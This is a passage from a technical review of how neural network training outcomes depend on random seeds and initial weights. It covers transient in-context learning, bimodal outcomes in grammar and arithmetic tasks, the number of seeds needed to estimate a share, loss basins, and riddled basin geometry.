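These experiments show how particular circuits interact. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more general reason why generalizing comes before memorizing. They use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best available response to a task under limited resources. In three settings, they compare a memorizing predictor, which assumes that every input comes from one of the training tasks, with a generalizing predictor, which allows for any task of the same kind. In one setting, the task is to predict the next ball drawn from an urn whose mix of balls is unknown.

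After t training steps, they set the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing to

η = γ · t^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training data. K_G and K_M measure their complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing a computer program for each predictor together with the data it needs. The memorizing program stores every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. The network's output is a mix of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing predictor.

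Early in training the complexity term is larger, and it favours generalizing. But memorizing fits the training data better, so the first term grows with t and eventually wins. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

t\* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 1/2, doubling the complexity term would make the switch four times as late.

This formula needs only three constants per map, whereas the weighted mix that Park and colleagues use has to be fitted separately at every point. That would take over 900 weights for many of the maps that Wurgaft and colleagues drew. They fitted the formula on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and it also predicted the other 20% well. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average.

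This account also covers cases that an explanation based on induction heads can't. Generalization fades on the urn task even in one-layer transformers, which never form induction heads there. If the two predictors fit the training data equally well, L_G − L_M is zero and memorizing never takes over, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' experiment using identical drawings.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how training makes this trade-off or which parts of a network are involved. This matters because Gibson and colleagues moved a phase border by slowing induction heads, without changing how well either algorithm fits the data or how long its program is. The formula could match the shift only if its fitted constants changed, and it would not explain why they did. Program length may also be a poor measure of how easy an algorithm is for a transformer. The formula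 also implies that an untrained network generalizes perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only after a minimum amount of training.

The formula doesn't include the seed either. Each fit uses 11 training runs and produces one curve for each level of diversity. A weight of 0.3 on memorizing describes the output of a single network, so it doesn't mean that 30% of runs will memorize.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether transience requires competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to training inputs. The similarity rule is fixed before training, so the method can't develop circuits. They trained it on in-context linear regression with 16 training tasks. As the number of training examples grew, the error on training tasks fell steadily, while the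 error on new tasks fell and then rose.

One explanation is that the memorizing solution is a sum of polynomial pieces, and kernel regression learns the simpler ones first. The pieces up to degree three add up to something close to the generalizing solution, so on this view a model generalizes when it is partway to memorizing. In an experiment with transformers, removing the finer statistical details of the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same made memorization come much later, as the theory predicted.

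This means that fading alone is weak evidence of competition between circuits. The evidence for the circuits that Gibson and colleagues found on a different task still holds, because they altered those circuits directly and observed the effects.

### Phases that training leaves

Kernel regression has a single solution for any given training set, so it has no rival basins, but it still goes through a generalizing phase. The toy network of two competing circuits can behave similarly. At r = 2.5 and s = 1, its only attractor is the first circuit. But if the first circuit starts at a strength of one billionth and the second at 0.01, the second reaches 90% of full strength at about time 7 and stays above that level until about time 17, when the first replaces it. At time 12, the second circuit is fully formed and shows no obvious sign that it is about to disappear.

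Training leaves the pair inference phase at N = 64, so that phase is not an attractor and has no basin of attraction. A phase diagram with training time as an axis therefore differs from a basin account, which describes the final algorithm each starting point leads to. Each row of the map by Park and colleagues shows which algorithm the network uses at each step of training under one recipe. The map could be correct even if every starting point led to the same final algorithm.

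It can be hard to tell whether a phase is permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the switch to memorizing on the urn task by training for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, although 100,000 had been enough with fewer urns. Singh and colleagues added MLPs to their two-layer network and found that, in one setting, in-context learning faded and then came back, so they were reluctant to say where such networks end up.

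Gibson and colleagues estimate that pair inference becomes permanent above about 7,000 chains. They measured how long networks took to start memorizing after pair inference appeared. This delay grew so steeply with the number of chains that, if the trend continued, it would become infinite at about 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, gives a similar number. Both the permanence and the threshold are extrapolations, because no finite run can show that a network will never memorize. If they are right, pair inference is an attractor above 7,000 chains and temporary between 94 and 7,000.

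The split of the 64 runs with 94 chains into two groups may therefore not be evidence of two basins. Since 94 is far below 7,000, the runs that formed an induction head should later switch to pair retrieval, and the other runs should reach pair retrieval by the direct route. The seed would then determine which route a run takes but not which algorithm it ends with. The published histogram can't confirm this, because it shows when each run reached pair inference but not what the run did afterwards.

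Musat and colleagues' map of induction heads comes closer to describing basins of attraction because they varied the initial weights and kept the training recipe fixed, though their runs lasted at most 12,000 steps.

A difference in timing can also look like a difference between basins. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the initial weights affected when in-context learning faded. If we stop two such runs at the same step, one may still copy from the context while the other already relies on memory because it is further along. Longer training can help separate the two explanations, because only a difference between basins should persist.

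## Grammar and arithmetic tasks where one recipe gives two kinds of model

Measuring an outcome distribution takes many runs of one recipe. Researchers have trained networks on grammar and arithmetic tasks, using 50 to 250 random seeds per recipe. The networks are almost perfect on inputs that resemble their training data, but they often split into two groups on inputs of a different kind. The researchers sorted the networks mainly by their answers, without the kind of internal analysis that separated Clocks from Pizzas.

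### Two rules that fit the same examples

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. When the statement has two auxiliaries, a learner has to know which one to move. The linear rule moves the first one, while the hierarchical rule, which English follows, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
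|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | the same question |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers only on questions of the first kind, where both rules give the same answer, and tested them on the second kind. A transformer that follows the linear rule scores 0% on this out-of-distribution test, and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

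The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy. Copying involves no choice of auxiliary, so these statements could include centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another, as "who doesn't sing" does. In the other type, right-branching sentences, the extra clause comes at the end. A network can predict the verbs of a right-branching sentence from the words just before them, but in a centre-embedded sentence it has to keep track of the main subject through the interrupting clause.

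Every recipe used the same question examples and the same 50 seeds, and each run lasted 300,000 steps. All the networks were perfect on new questions of the ambiguous kind. The copied statements changed how often the networks learned the hierarchical rule. None of the 50 learned it when the statements included no centre-embedded sentences, and most did when all the statements were centre-embedded.

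A second task, tense inflection, gave similar results. The network had to put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun and gives "smile", while the hierarchical rule gives "smiles". As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%, more seeds followed the hierarchical rule. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences but around chance on centre-embedded ones, so one network can treat the two sentence types differently.

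### Runs that settle and runs that don't

Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 steps and measured its accuracy A on the out-of-distribution test. They summarized the instability of a run by its total variation, the average change in accuracy from one saved network to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) · sum over t of |A(t) − A(t−1)|

Here |T| is the number of saved networks, about 150 per run. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, while one that jumps between 30% and 70% at every save has 40.

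They then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixes of copied statements. In every mix, the stable runs (those with low total variation) ended near 0% or 100% accuracy. Mixes with mostly centre-embedded statements favoured the hierarchical rule, and mixes with mostly right-branching statements favoured the linear rule. With 10% right-branching statements, the stable runs split between the two rules. Even 1% sharply lowered the median accuracy.

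This result doesn't follow from the definition, because a run that stayed at 60% would also have low total variation. Instability and intermediate accuracy may be linked because a small change in the weights can reverse many of a network's answers if it only slightly prefers one rule, but will change few of them if its preference is strong. Some of the swings may therefore come from small movements of the weights.

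Other runs never settled. On the original version of the data, every run had 0% out-of-distribution accuracy around when its training loss levelled off. That accuracy later rose in many runs, often with wide swings, and in some the swings continued until the end of training even though the learning rate was shrinking. In-distribution accuracy stayed steady, so it couldn't be used to detect the instability. More runs were unstable when the data mixed the two sentence types.

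Qin and colleagues say that the scores are clearly bimodal only when they exclude the unstable runs. The shares then describe only the stable runs, just as the map of Clocks and Pizzas covered only circular ones. A map with two basins would not be able to place the unstable runs in either basin, because they never stayed with either rule.

Some stable runs follow neither rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to familiar structures and similar ones. On very different structures they scored about 25%, which is chance. Training was unstable with between 5 and 20 structures, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. So the finding that stable runs follow a general rule depends on varied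 training data.

### Two clusters in arithmetic

Addition, where the right answer is unambiguous, gives a similar split. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The networks wrote their answers backwards and received hints marking each digit's position, which makes it easier to extend addition to longer numbers. The researchers trained 200 seeds of each network size, varying the number of layers in one series and the number of attention heads per layer in the other.

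The smallest networks all failed on 40 digits. A group of highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. An appendix to their paper lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest clusters, so the depth threshold may be slightly lower. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to count upwards from one number to another, using 250 seeds per size. Every one-layer network, whatever its width, counted almost perfectly at the training length and failed at twice that length.

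Above the threshold, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common score jumped from low to high. For example, if the success rate rises from 45% to 55%, the most common outcome switches from failure to success, although the outcome has changed in only a tenth of the runs. Similarly, in the toy network of two competing circuits, the first circuit becomes possible once r/s passes 1/2 but prevails in half of the runs only at r/s = 1.

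Researchers who study how abilities grow with network size often train only one network at each size. Their curve jumps if the run at one size fails by chance and the run at the next size succeeds. Zhao and colleagues could find both smooth and abrupt curves among their own runs by choosing different seeds. A seed number doesn't itself make a curve smooth or abrupt, because it produces unrelated initial weights at each network size.

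The success rate can also fall as networks grow. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as four-layer networks became wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths, even though the successful runs kept improving with width.

### Whether the score creates the clusters

Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every digit is right, so it can make a small difference in degree between two networks look like a difference in kind. If a network gets each of 40 digits right independently with a probability of 90%, it will get the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99.9% per digit, that figure is 96%.

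Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored the networks with a smooth measure based on loss. For each test sequence they took the loss on the token that the network predicted worst, and then averaged over sequences:

error = average over sequences of (largest loss on any token)

The two clusters remained in the addition task. In counting, the failing runs were more spread out and the separation was weaker.

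A smooth score can still create clusters by squeezing values towards its ends. If networks' log-odds for the hierarchical answer followed a normal distribution across seeds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, about 23% of networks would give that answer a probability above 90%, and another 23% would give it less than 10%. Only 5% would fall between 45% and 55%. A histogram of these probabilities would have two peaks, even though the distribution of log-odds has only one. The corresponding loss, −log(probability), would have one peak near zero and a long tail.

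Clusters in the loss are therefore better evidence than clusters in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found loss clusters in question formation too, after training 80 seeds for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had. They used Hartigan's dip test to measure how far the losses departed from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, and the departure was statistically significant.

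In this experiment, 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, while the three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule fully. If so, network size affects whether there are two outcomes, as well as how often each occurs. Some six-layer runs still followed the linear rule when every copied statement was centre-embedded, perhaps because the sentences were not varied enough.

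### A language model with new top layers

Because training a large language model 80 times from scratch would be very expensive, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For each mix, they did this 80 times with different random weights.

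| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most runs near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| above 20% | all runs at about 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a run near 0% isn't producing valid choices. The split at the 10% mix is therefore mainly between models that have relearned the answer format and models that haven't. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached at least about 25% in every run at that mix.

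The loss on MMLU was also bimodal at 10%, with a dip-test p-value below 0.001. At 5%, the failing models formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the same kind of runs, so general differences in how well training went don't fully explain the clusters on MMLU.

All 80 runs started from the same pretrained lower layers, though, and those layers already held most of what the model had learned. The shares describe how often this one model relearns a format after losing its top layers, and a different pretraining run might give different shares.

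*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with models trained from scratch. The study used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

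Success came suddenly, at different times in different runs, and coincided with the appearance of attention heads that copy from earlier tokens. To test whether these heads mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. The experiment gives a mechanism for the difference between success and failure, but each test of success used a single prompt, and ten seeds are too few to measure precisely what share of runs succeed.

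### How many seeds a share needs

If 15 of 50 runs reach a rule, the observed share is 30%, but the true share could easily be 20% or 40%. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For k successes in n independent runs, it extends from the lower to the upper value of

(k + z²/2 ± z·√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

With z = 1.96, the interval contains the true share in about 95% of repeated experiments. For 15 out of 50, it runs from 19% to 44%.

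| Runs | Runs that reach the rule | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 80 | 24 | 21% to 41% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many runs. The addition experiments use 200 seeds per size, which is enough to follow a gradual rise in the success rate, while 50 seeds show only large differences.

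Even when every run gives the same result, the true success rate is uncertain. The ten successes out of ten in the Pythia experiment are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. If 6% of runs without centre-embedded statements reached the hierarchical rule, a set of 50 would still include no such run about 5% of the time, so finding none in 50 doesn't show that the rule is unreachable without those statements.

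Some reported proportions come from very few runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports that six of eight training runs escaped a stall and the other two stayed stuck, which gives a 95% interval of 41% to 93% for the escape rate. The split is still informative, and the paper sensibly gives average scores both for all runs and for the escaping runs alone.

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than describing one. If the true shares are 30% and 40%, we would need about 350 independent runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 runs of each, the difference would have to be about 27 percentage points. Changing the data often had a larger effect than that in the experiments by Qin and colleagues, where some mixes gave almost entirely one rule, but a comparison of two neighbouring mixes could easily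 mislead.

Using the same seeds for both recipes can make a difference between them easier to detect if a seed that succeeds with one tends to succeed with the other. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two architectures this way. In that comparison, it takes 93 seeds to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of seeds that acquire a skill, and 369 to detect a difference of 5 points.

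When a recipe produces two kinds of model, running more seeds makes the average score more precise but doesn't make it show how often training fails. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to recognize false answers, with 59 runs for each of 36 recipes. In one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required standard, several of them close to chance. The average lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored.

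### From clusters of answers to algorithms

Networks whose scores cluster together need not use similar algorithms. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* examines 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. On the training data, the networks could answer correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing symbols were equal or that the symbols were properly nested. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as "))((", which pass the first check and fail the second. Counting gives a score of 0% on this test, and checking nesting gives 100%.

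A third cluster of networks scored about 55%. By comparing answers string by string, the researchers found that these networks looked only at the first symbol. This gave the right answer on the roughly 55% of test strings that happened to begin with a closing parenthesis. From the score alone, the networks could be mistaken for an even mixture of the two expected rules. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, but 12 other one-layer networks trained without weight decay learned to count.

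Networks in the nesting cluster also differed internally. Many had attention heads that tracked where the nesting went wrong, and these heads came in two types. When the researchers forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier symbol, nesting accuracy fell in networks with the first type and rose in networks with the second. Both types were associated with the nesting rule, but only the first helped carry it out.

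The same researchers examined 79 question-formation networks that differed essentially only in their seed. Networks with a head that focused on the main auxiliary were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule. But disabling such heads changed accuracy on the hierarchical test by less than one percentage point on average, so these tests don't show which circuit carries out the rule. "Hierarchical" describes the networks' answers, which several different algorithms may produce.

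### From clusters to attractors

As with the fading of in-context learning, a difference in timing can look like a difference between attractors. Suppose that a run without a skill has a 1% chance of acquiring it in every 1,000 steps, and never loses it afterwards. After 143,000 steps, the length of the Pythia runs, 76% of runs would have the skill. The runs' scores would form two clean groups, even though every run would eventually acquire the skill. After twice as many steps, 94% would have it.

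Question formation could work partly like this, because the runs on the original data all scored 0% before some of them moved to the hierarchical rule. The runs still at 0% might have needed more time. Zhao and colleagues doubled the training time and the lower cluster remained, which is evidence against a delay but doesn't rule out a long one. Both groups also reduced the learning rate during training, and smaller steps can make a run look settled when it has only slowed down.

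Biologists have met the same problem in populations of cells. A gene is bistable if it can have two stable levels of activity under the same conditions. In *Bistability versus Bimodal Distributions in Gene Regulatory Processes from Population Balance*, Shu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) simulated bacteria and found that the number of clusters in the cells' protein levels is not a reliable sign of bistability. Cells with only one stable level formed two clusters because they carried different numbers of copies of a piece of DNA. The simulations also produced a single cluster from cells with two stable levels, because those cells affected one another through a shared chemical.

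The first case has a close parallel here. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the seed also determined which training examples each run received, so different samples could lead to different results even if each sample allowed only one result. The second case has no close parallel because separate training runs don't affect one another.

Stronger evidence for separate attractors has to come from the weights or the course of training. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined both in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using copies of the language model BERT that had been trained further on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Some copies relied heavily on whether the two sentences shared words, while others were more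 sensitive to sentence structure.

The researchers measured the loss along the straight line between each pair of copies to find out which ones shared a loss basin, in the sense that Kwok and colleagues use. The loss stayed low between copies with the same strategy but rose in the middle between copies with different strategies. This barrier appeared in the loss on ordinary test data, where both kinds of copy did well, so the clusters were not a product of the special test sentences. However, a barrier on the straight line doesn't completely separate two solutions, because a curved path with low loss often connects them.

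Tracking models during training gives more direct evidence. Juneja and colleagues followed copies from both clusters as they trained on a task that asked whether two questions meant the same thing. Copies near the middle of a cluster moved further into it, as expected if each cluster surrounds an attractor. Some word-matching copies near the edge drifted towards the other cluster, so their strategy partway through training was not their final one. A comparable test for the grammar and addition networks would slightly disturb the weights of settled runs, then train them further at a constant learning rate. If both clusters are attractors, most runs should return to the one they came from.

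## Finely intermixed basins and the limits of explaining one run

If two clusters of networks surround two attractors, and every run sees the data in the same order, then a run's initial weights determine which attractor it reaches. Whether anyone could predict or explain the outcome from those weights depends on the shape of the basins. In the toy network of two competing circuits with equal growth rates, knowing which circuit started out stronger was enough. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that real basins can be so finely intermixed that measuring the initial weights more precisely hardly improves predictions. They have since retitled the paper and revised it, including some of its numbers.

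### Smooth, fractal and riddled boundaries

Suppose we know a run's initial weights only to within an error ε. Let f(ε) be the chance that two runs whose initial weights differ by about that much end in different attractors. For small ε, this chance often follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The number φ is called the uncertainty exponent. To halve f, we have to divide ε by 2^(1/φ).

A smooth boundary has an exponent of 1. In the toy network, with r = s = 1 and initial strengths between 0 and 0.02, random errors of up to 0.0003 in each strength change the outcome of about 1% of runs. Errors a tenth as large change about 0.1%.

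A fractal boundary shows new detail however far we zoom in. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found one by training a small network many millions of times from the same initial weights, with different learning rates for its two layers. Some pairs of learning rates made training converge and others made the loss blow up. The border between them showed new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude of scale. This is a phase diagram, not a map of basins, because its axes are hyperparameters. Parts of the border are simple rather than fractal, such as where the first layer's learning rate is so tiny that only the output layer learns.

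A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), Sohl-Dickstein's borders had dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. A border with a dimension below 2 takes up no area, so a pair of learning rates chosen at random almost certainly lies off it. Training then turns out the same way throughout a region around that pair, though the region may be very small.

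In a riddled basin, every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one, and those others take up some volume. The basin is like a sponge in which every piece, however small, contains holes.

The exponent equals the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the boundary, so we can put these cases on one scale:

| Boundary | φ | Extra precision needed to halve f |
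|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 2 times |
| Thin fractal, dimension 1.17 in a plane | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| Thin fractal, dimension 1.55 in a plane | 0.45 | 4.7 times |
| Ly and Gong's four-weight network | 0.08 | about 5,800 times |
| Thin fractal, dimension 1.98 in a plane | 0.02 | about 10^15 times |

A small exponent doesn't prove that a basin is riddled, since a thin but very crumpled border can have a smaller exponent than a riddled basin. Arguing that a basin is riddled also requires explaining where its holes come from.

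### A network with four weights

Ly and Gong give that account for a network with two neurons, each with an input weight u and an output weight v:

N(x) = ½ [v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)]

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve through zero. Training uses all eight data points at every step, so the initial weights are the only source of randomness.

If the two neurons start out identical, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. These states form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. On a second plane, each neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's. From random starting points, training mostly approaches one of these two planes or diverges, with the weights growing without limit.

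At a learning rate of 2.7, the weights keep jumping around on a chaotic attractor that lies in a plane. Runs that reach the attractor stay there, but small differences between them grow. On average, each step brings a nearby run closer to the plane, but in some places on the attractor the steps push it away. In the first version of the paper, which used a learning rate of 2.5, the distance to the plane shrank by about 6% per step on average, but it grew during a quarter of all 32-step stretches and just under 1% of 512-step stretches. A nearby run that spends long enough in the repelling places escapes to the other plane or diverges. Close to every point of the attractor there are starting points from which runs escape, and these are the holes in its basin.

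Ly and Gong mapped the destinations of about four million starting points on a flat slice through the space. The map looks like a butterfly, and patches that seem to be a single colour contain specks of the others when magnified. To measure the exponent φ, they trained 10,000 pairs of networks at each separation ε and counted the share of pairs whose destinations differed. With φ = 0.08, halving that share requires a separation 2^12.5, or about 5,800, times smaller, and cutting it to a tenth requires one about 3 trillion times smaller. The first version of the paper reported an exponent of 0.0126, at which halving the share would require a separation almost 24 orders of magnitude smaller.

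Riddling depends heavily on the learning rate. The same network shows none at 0.1 and a mixture of solid and riddled regions at 1. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved a related result for an even simpler problem, finding two numbers whose product is a given target. Each starting point has a critical learning rate, above which training no longer converges. If the target is 1 and the numbers start at 2 and 0, that rate is about 0.83. Training is stable at lower rates, but close to the critical rate, arbitrarily small changes in the starting point can send it to very different solutions, even though the border between converging and diverging starts is smooth. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the border fractal. So the final solution can be very sensitive to the initial weights without any riddling.

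Riddling is strictly a property of endless training. After any fixed number of steps, the weights of the four-weight network are a continuous function of its initial weights, so a small enough change can't move a run from one plane to the other. Ly and Gong also argue that the eventual destination is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict it correctly for practically all starting points. But anyone can still find out where a run will be after 1,000 steps by training it for that long.

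### Half a million larger networks

Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks to look for the same pattern at a larger scale. Their main example is a VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier, which they shrank to 12,036 weights. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits after deliberately mislabelling half the training images. The wrong labels made the task harder and made neurons vanish sooner, which shortened the experiments.

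A neuron vanishes when all its incoming and outgoing weights shrink to zero. It then has no effect on the output and receives no gradient, so it stays at zero. Ly and Gong defined a network's destination as the set of neurons whose weights had almost vanished after 30 passes through the data. On a grid of 255 by 255 starting points, they found 1,772 different destinations, scattered almost like noise.

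They then made tiny random changes of size ε to one set of initial weights and trained the results with identical batches. Over ten orders of magnitude in ε, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002. Even if the exponent were 0.002, halving the chance of a different destination would take about 10^150 times more precision. The result was the same on ordinary processors, where every calculation is exactly repeatable, so accumulated hardware noise can't explain it. When they flipped the last bit of a single weight, about 61% of the networks reached the same destination as the original. In about 48% of pairs of such networks, one would reach that destination and the other wouldn't.

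The flat line shows extreme sensitivity, but either true riddling or basins with very thin, solid stripes could produce it. The VGG-12 trained for about 14,000 steps. If a difference between two runs grew by only 0.2% per step, it would be more than a trillion times larger by the end, so even the smallest change Ly and Gong could test might cross many stripes. Stripes that thin would make a run as hard to predict as riddling would. The case for riddling in large networks therefore relies on an argument from the small network. Large networks also have symmetries that trap training, and other researchers have found signs of chaos in them, but Ly and Gong couldn't directly check whether they meet the mathematical conditions for riddling.

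The networks differed less in their answers than in where they ended up after training. Ly and Gong measured churn, the share of test examples on which two networks give different answers, and it averaged 2.9% in the main experiment. The networks got about 2.4% of test images wrong, so two of them could disagree on at most about 4.8%. Churn was therefore large compared with that maximum, but two networks still gave the same answer on about 97% of images.

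Churn was 3.5% without the false labels, so riddling-like behaviour doesn't depend on them. It was much higher in the language model BERT, which Ly and Gong trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Copies that started out slightly different disagreed on 27% of reviews on average, and making the initial difference ten orders of magnitude smaller didn't reduce the disagreement. With a learning rate 500 times lower, they disagreed on only 0.1%. The learning rate therefore matters, but this is weaker evidence about the shape of the basins, because training at such a low rate may barely move the weights.

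Ly and Gong conjecture a trade-off between performance and reproducibility, because the VGG-12 learned fastest and most accurately at the learning rate where they found riddling. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) found that the learning rate that trained networks fastest was also one at which small differences grew from nearly every starting point, which gives the conjecture some support. But the trade-off didn't appear in the VGG-12 trained without false labels, so it isn't a general rule.

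### When in training a small change matters

Researchers knew about this sensitivity before anyone proposed riddling as the cause. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reported that changing one weight by the smallest amount a computer can store made the performance of trained models vary about as much as any other source of randomness did. A near-zero exponent would explain why the size of the change hardly matters.

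Kwok and colleagues tested how this sensitivity changes by altering copies of a network at different moments during training. Their main network was a ResNet-20, another image classifier, which they trained for 25,000 steps on small photographs from ten categories. They compared the finished original, with weights θ, and the finished copy, with weights θ′, by the height of the loss barrier between them:

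barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line between the networks. If both have a loss of 0.13 and the loss rises to 1.13 halfway between them, the barrier is 1.

At the start of training, changes as small as 0.01% of the initial weights' overall size produced large barriers. Changing a single weight by less than normal hardware error also produced large barriers. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the weights' initial size produced any barrier.

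A barrier could arise merely because the two networks had the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers remained. A better matching method might have lowered them, but the networks started out almost identical, so matching should have been easy.

A wider, shallower network and a slower rise in the learning rate both reduced the sensitivity, but even together they didn't remove it. According to the main text, larger batches also reduce it and weight decay increases it, but the appendix reports the opposite for both. The distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially over training the way it would in a simple chaotic system, so it's still unclear how such small changes come to matter.

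We can't tell from this loss of sensitivity during training whether basins are riddled, because it can happen either way. In a riddled basin, the holes take up less and less of the space as a run approaches its attractor, so small changes should matter less, though they should never stop mattering entirely. A run also becomes less sensitive as it moves away from a smooth boundary.

A training run can be more sensitive to small changes partway through than at the start. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a small language model for 5,000 steps and altered copies of it at ten points during training. A weight change of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 altered the model's first choice of next token in 35.7% of cases after another 200 steps, while the loss hardly changed. The same change at step 4,000 had little effect. In runs with two other seeds, the most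 sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

Many of the altered predictions were probably close calls. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the optimizer's memory of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights, so the weights partway through training don't determine by themselves where a run will go. More pre-training doesn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable. For some language tasks, Kwok and colleagues found the largest barriers when they started from the model with the longest pre-training.

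### From vanished neurons to algorithms

None of these experiments identified the algorithms of the finished networks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that whether training is sensitive to initial conditions depends on what we count as a small change in those conditions and a significant difference in the outcome. Classifying outcomes by which neurons vanished makes very fine distinctions between them.

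Apart from showing which runs diverge, the riddled map of the four-weight network separates outcomes that nobody studying algorithms would distinguish. Reversing the signs of both weights of one neuron moves a network from one plane to the other, but the two minus signs cancel, so the output stays the same for every input. The two planes therefore contain the same functions, computed in the same way.

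The 1,772 destinations of the VGG-12 probably include similar duplicates. In a layer of 12 neurons, five can vanish in 792 ways, and all 792 could leave the same network with its neurons in a different order. Some of the destinations may also be temporary, since Ly and Gong expect the map to change with further training. If neuron 3 has vanished from one network after 30 passes, and neurons 3 and 7 from another, the first network may still lose neuron 7 with more training.

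A hundred riddled basins might all belong to networks that use algorithm A, and another hundred to networks that use B. If each group fills its own solid region, the boundary between A and B is smooth, and we could predict the algorithm from the initial weights without being able to predict which neurons will vanish. But A and B could also be intermixed as finely as the individual basins are. Measuring churn can't tell us which case holds, because networks can disagree on hard images while using the same algorithm, or agree on nearly every image while using different ones.

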